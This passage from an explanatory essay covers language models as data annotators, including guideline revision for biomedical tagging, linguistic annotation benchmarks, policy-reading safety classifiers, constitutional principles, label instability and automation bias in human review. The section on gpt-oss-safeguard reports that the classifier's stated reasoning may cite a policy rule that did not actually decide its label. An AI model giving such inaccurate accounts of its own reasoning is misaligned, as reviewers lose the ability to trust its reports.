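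Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, object to calling a model biased without saying what it deviates from. There is no agreed standard for most of what a chatbot writes, so they would ask whose position the model takes. In DICES, for example, the gap between experts and crowd could mean that the crowd missed many unsafe answers, if Google's policy is the standard, or that the experts, who also write the rater guidelines, were too strict, if the standard is the public's view.

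Some of these disputes are easier to resolve when a company separates questions of fact from its choice of a rule. One question of fact is whether the reply about the lynching tree would distress Black users, and Black raters' answers are better evidence on this than White raters'. The company still has to choose how much distress makes an answer unsafe, and more raters can inform that choice but not settle it.

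## Guidelines given to a language model instead of a person

Once a company has settled on a guideline, it can ask a language model to apply it. A developer puts the guideline and a post in the prompt and asks for a label in a format that a program can read. For the vermin post, the model might return *cannot judge without context* and a sentence explaining why. The program then sends the next post with the same guideline.

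A platform can act on these labels directly, by removing a post or passing it to a moderator. It can also use many of them to train a smaller, cheaper classifier, in which case the language model takes the annotators' place. If the language model compares two chatbot answers instead of labelling posts, its choices can be used to train a reward model, just as people's choices are.

### A guideline for disease names

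Two experiments on the NCBI Disease Corpus show how much a guideline written for people helps a model. The corpus consists of 793 abstracts of medical papers in which experts marked 6,892 mentions of diseases. Annotators had to mark the exact words and choose one of four categories:

- a specific disease, such as Wilson's disease
- a disease class, such as "inherited disorder"
- a composite mention, such as "breast and ovarian cancer"
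- a modifier, which is a disease name that describes another noun, as in "breast cancer families"

Much of what new annotators learn in training is never written in the guideline. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, argue that a model needs this training written down. They simulated the training instead of transcribing real sessions. GPT-4o labelled five abstracts, a program compared its labels with the gold labels and listed the errors, and GPT-4o then explained the errors and revised the guideline. In another version, a human expert revised the guideline using GPT-4o's report. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1.

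| Instructions | Exact words and category | Exact words, any category |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Original guideline | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Guideline revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Guideline revised by the expert | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The expert's revision was better only at sorting diseases into categories. It raised the score for modifiers from 0.22 to 0.51, but lowered the score for composite mentions, which are rare, from 0.42 to 0.07.

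Some of GPT-4o's errors were reasonable readings that broke the corpus's conventions. It often skipped "tumor", which the corpus counts as a disease because its underlying medical vocabulary does. It also skipped "APC", the name of both a disease and a gene. Kim and colleagues concede that experts labelling the corpus today would probably mark "APC" as a gene.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), by three members of the team, then tested newer models on this corpus and two others, BC5CDR, which also covers chemicals, and BioRED, which also covers chemicals and genes. Each model revised the guideline using ten abstracts and then labelled 100 others.

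| Corpus | Model | Short prompt | Original guideline | Revised guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| NCBI | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BioRED | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
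| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The original guideline helped in all nine cases, and most on the NCBI corpus, whose four categories a model could hardly guess. Revising the guideline helped much less. Four of the nine gains from revision were statistically significant, but the tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only improvement. With two-sided tests, only GPT-5's gain on BioRED would be clearly significant. Even GPT-5's best score on the NCBI corpus was well below the 87.5% agreement between human annotators.

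With the guideline, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored 0.01 to 0.26 higher than versions that reasoned little or not at all. But reasoning also helped in seven of nine comparisons without the guideline, so the advantage isn't limited to following written rules. Small models were a poor fit for the method. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.10 with the short prompt and 0.07 with the guideline, and the researchers left such models out of the main experiment.

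The table below shows GPT-5's first revision of the NCBI guideline, in simplified wording, and its effect on two sentences.

| | Original guideline | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for disease class | A family of several specific diseases | Also label each condition in a list that describes a patient or syndrome, but not general terms such as "complications" |
| A family with microcephaly, short stature and a third condition | Missed all three | Labelled all three correctly |
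| A disorder "characterized by copper accumulation" | Correctly left "copper accumulation" unlabelled | Wrongly labelled it a disease class |

In the ten abstracts, the new rule cut the number of missed disease classes from seven to one. The rule is to label "coordinated headless phenotype/pathology complements", a phrase that a linguist can work out but many doctors could not. A guideline revised by a model for a model may therefore be worse for people. But revising the BioRED guideline with GPT-5 cost only about $4 and took 28 minutes.

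### Nine linguistic tasks

The newest models do much better when somebody has already marked the words to label. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and nine tasks in English, though few models did all nine. In one task, the models had to decide whether forms such as *loues* in Middle English texts meant "loaf" or another word, such as "love". The best runs were more than 99% accurate, compared with 93% for an experienced postgraduate and 99% for a professor. On the uses of *like* in conversation, the best models reached about 95%, compared with the 98% reported for human experts.

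These are the best results from many runs, so a researcher who picks a model and runs it once should expect somewhat worse results. The models also sometimes failed to follow explicit rules. When instructed to modernise old spelling but leave proper names alone, the most accurate model still changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter".

Some tagging conventions are apparently easier to show a model than to describe in a guideline. Tichý and colleagues had models tag parts of speech in 18th-century letters, using more than 100 labels, many of them rare. They gave the models either a detailed guide or a set of letters that experts had already tagged. Accuracy was about the same, but models given the tagged letters scored roughly 10% higher on a measure that counts rare labels as much as common ones.

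### A classifier that reads the policy

A conventional abuse filter learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of posts that annotators labelled by following it, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that instead take the user's policy and a text as input and return a label with their reasoning. A games forum could write a policy on cheating, and a harbour town's forum could add a line to its hate speech policy explaining that residents often complain about boatloads of cruise passengers. The model could use this information on the next post, but someone who knows the town would have to add it to the policy.

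OpenAI tested the models by applying several policies to each text at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3%, GPT-5 43.2% and an internal OpenAI tool 52.2%. These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual decisions. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that made 93% of its individual decisions correctly would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy per decision.

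OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. Those models are also too slow and expensive to check everything, so the company uses small classifiers to pick out texts for its internal tool to examine. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments, so it depends on human labels too.

The model's reasoning could help a linguist sort errors by cause, since human annotators rarely record which rule they applied. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that does not reflect the policy. The model may therefore cite the rule on migrants to explain its label for the vermin post even if that rule did not decide the label.

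### Principles, discretion and constitutions

Guidelines for chatbot answers often consist of broad principles, which can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much room such principles leave for judgment. The study used two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had chosen the better or safer of two answers. For each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty or being helpful, GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair fitted the principle better, or whether neither did.

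In 80% to 85% of pairs, either all the principles that applied favoured the same answer or none applied. In the rest, at least two principles conflicted. When the principles agreed, people still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is unfair to the annotators. The researchers chose the 21 principles after the annotators had made their choices, and Anthropic had largely told its crowdworkers to use their own intuitions about what was harmful. Some of the disagreement may also come from GPT-4o misapplying the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own earlier judgments.

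For pairs on which principles conflicted, the researchers estimated a weight w for each principle, much like a chess rating:

P(annotator sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

Reward models use the same formula to compare answers. The researchers then ranked the principles by weight and counted how many pairs of principles a model and the human annotators ranked in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. On Anthropic's data, reward models that the researchers had trained on the human choices differed from the annotators on 14% to 21% of pairs, GPT-4o on 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. On the other dataset, the last three differed on only 16% to 25%. All three date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that two annotators can accept the same principles and still apply them very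 differently.

The same problem arises with a constitution, a developer's published statement of how its model should behave. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and revises its own answers using the constitution, and the revised answers serve as demonstrations. A model then uses the constitution to choose the better of two answers, and these choices replace human preference comparisons. The constitution serves as an annotation guideline, as do the written rules in OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards.

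Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model uses one principle at a time instead of weighing them all. Suppose the model compares two answers about the vermin post, one calling the post racist and one asking who was on the boat. A principle about opposing racism may favour the first answer, and a principle about accuracy the second, so the label depends on which principle the model draws. Over many comparisons, a principle that comes up more often has more influence on the labels, even if the constitution never ranks it higher. InstructGPT's guideline, by contrast, specified which aim annotators should put first when two conflicted.

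### Unstable labels

Rewording a prompt can change a model's labels even when the meaning stays the same. *Instruction bias* in human data has a similar cause, but a model can react to differences that a person would hardly notice. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several wordings of one prompt. Rearranging its clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found this instability mainly in tasks that require interpretation, which include most judgments about hate speech.

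People's labels also depend on how the task is presented. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, report that the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across five designs of the same task.

Some current models give different labels when the same prompt is repeated. Tichý and colleagues found that in the task on *like*, repeated runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro agreed with a kappa of only about 0.8, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels every time at its least random settings. Those identical labels were also less accurate, so a model's consistency does not show that its labels are correct.

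Ideally, a model's labels would change when the definition changes but not when only the wording does. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) compares the effects of these two kinds of change on the same texts, including 600 for hate speech. A linguist could run a similar check on a few hundred posts before using a prompt to label a million.

### Errors that lean one way

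A majority vote among three annotators who each mislabel 10% of posts independently is wrong on only 2.8% of posts. If three models all mislabel the same 10%, the vote is wrong on 10%, and the models' perfect agreement gives no sign of the errors. This is a real risk, because Tichý and colleagues found that all the models tended to confuse the same categories in a task on clauses with *-ing* verbs. In a task on correcting learners' prepositions, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, was generally more lenient than the human annotator and accepted phrases such as "I have been in Belfast". The model was not necessarily wrong, since the original annotators had no detailed criteria for what counted as an error.

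*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) counts harmful texts that a model passes separately from harmless texts that it flags, because a single accuracy figure cannot show which error the model tends to make.

### Languages with little documentation

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. The test measured general knowledge rather than labelling, but a model that has trouble understanding questions in Yoruba will probably also misread insults in the language. GPT-5.5, a newer model, also did worse in African American English.

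Old English seems to be an exception. It has no native speakers and few surviving texts, yet the best model found the right dictionary form for 98.7% of words. But scholars have studied the language for centuries, and the researchers gave the models grammatical information and had a program check their answers against a dictionary. Across 13 runs, the program corrected 2,715 wrong answers and changed 220 right ones to wrong ones. The harbour town's slang has many living speakers but no dictionary, so a program could not check a model's reading of it this way.

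Neither result tests cultural judgment directly. To test it, researchers need to know how much members of the community agree with one another. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which tested 17 models on hate speech, recruited 55 people to label 100 examples for this purpose. Without such a comparison, researchers may penalize a model for its labels on posts that Bangla speakers also disagree about.

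### People who check the model's labels

Having people review the model's suggestions is an obvious safeguard, but reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 Americans. Each participant saw ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so the results do not depend on how good any particular model was.

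Participants caught 82% of errors where a digit was wrong and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the rules in the instructions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

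When participants had to type the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The extra step made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, which is harmful only if the suggestions are often wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment of the same size and design as evidence of automation bias. However, Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the participants may have missed the errors in applying the rules because the rules were hard, not because they trusted the AI. Either way, an untrained reviewer is a weak safeguard against a model that misapplies a guideline.

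### The work that remains

Models can take over much of the labelling of clear cases and the relabelling after a rule changes. Tichý and colleagues conclude that, for their nine tasks, manual annotation would have been less efficient and at best marginally more accurate. A linguist can test a draft guideline on a model in minutes before paying people for a pilot. The annotators most likely to lose work are generalists who apply a written rule to ordinary posts.

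The linguist still has to decide what the labels mean, and must now write down conventions that annotators used to pick up in training or a chat room. Someone still has to sort errors by cause, including errors in the gold labels. Among 318 *-ing* clauses, the best model disagreed with the gold label on six, while the researchers found two gold labels that were wrong and 15 that were debatable. At that level of accuracy, a model may score higher only because it matches more of the annotators' mistakes. Using another model to settle the disputed cases does not solve this problem. Eckman and colleagues warn that evaluation becomes circular without people.

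Annotators who know a community label fewer but harder posts. A company might send them only the posts the model labels with low confidence, which saves money if that confidence is reliable. Tichý and colleagues found that it was reliable in some runs but not in others. A model with no information about the cruise ships may label the vermin post as being about migrants with high confidence, so nobody from the harbour would see it. Residents would have a chance to correct the label only if the company also sent them a random sample of the model's high-confidence labels.
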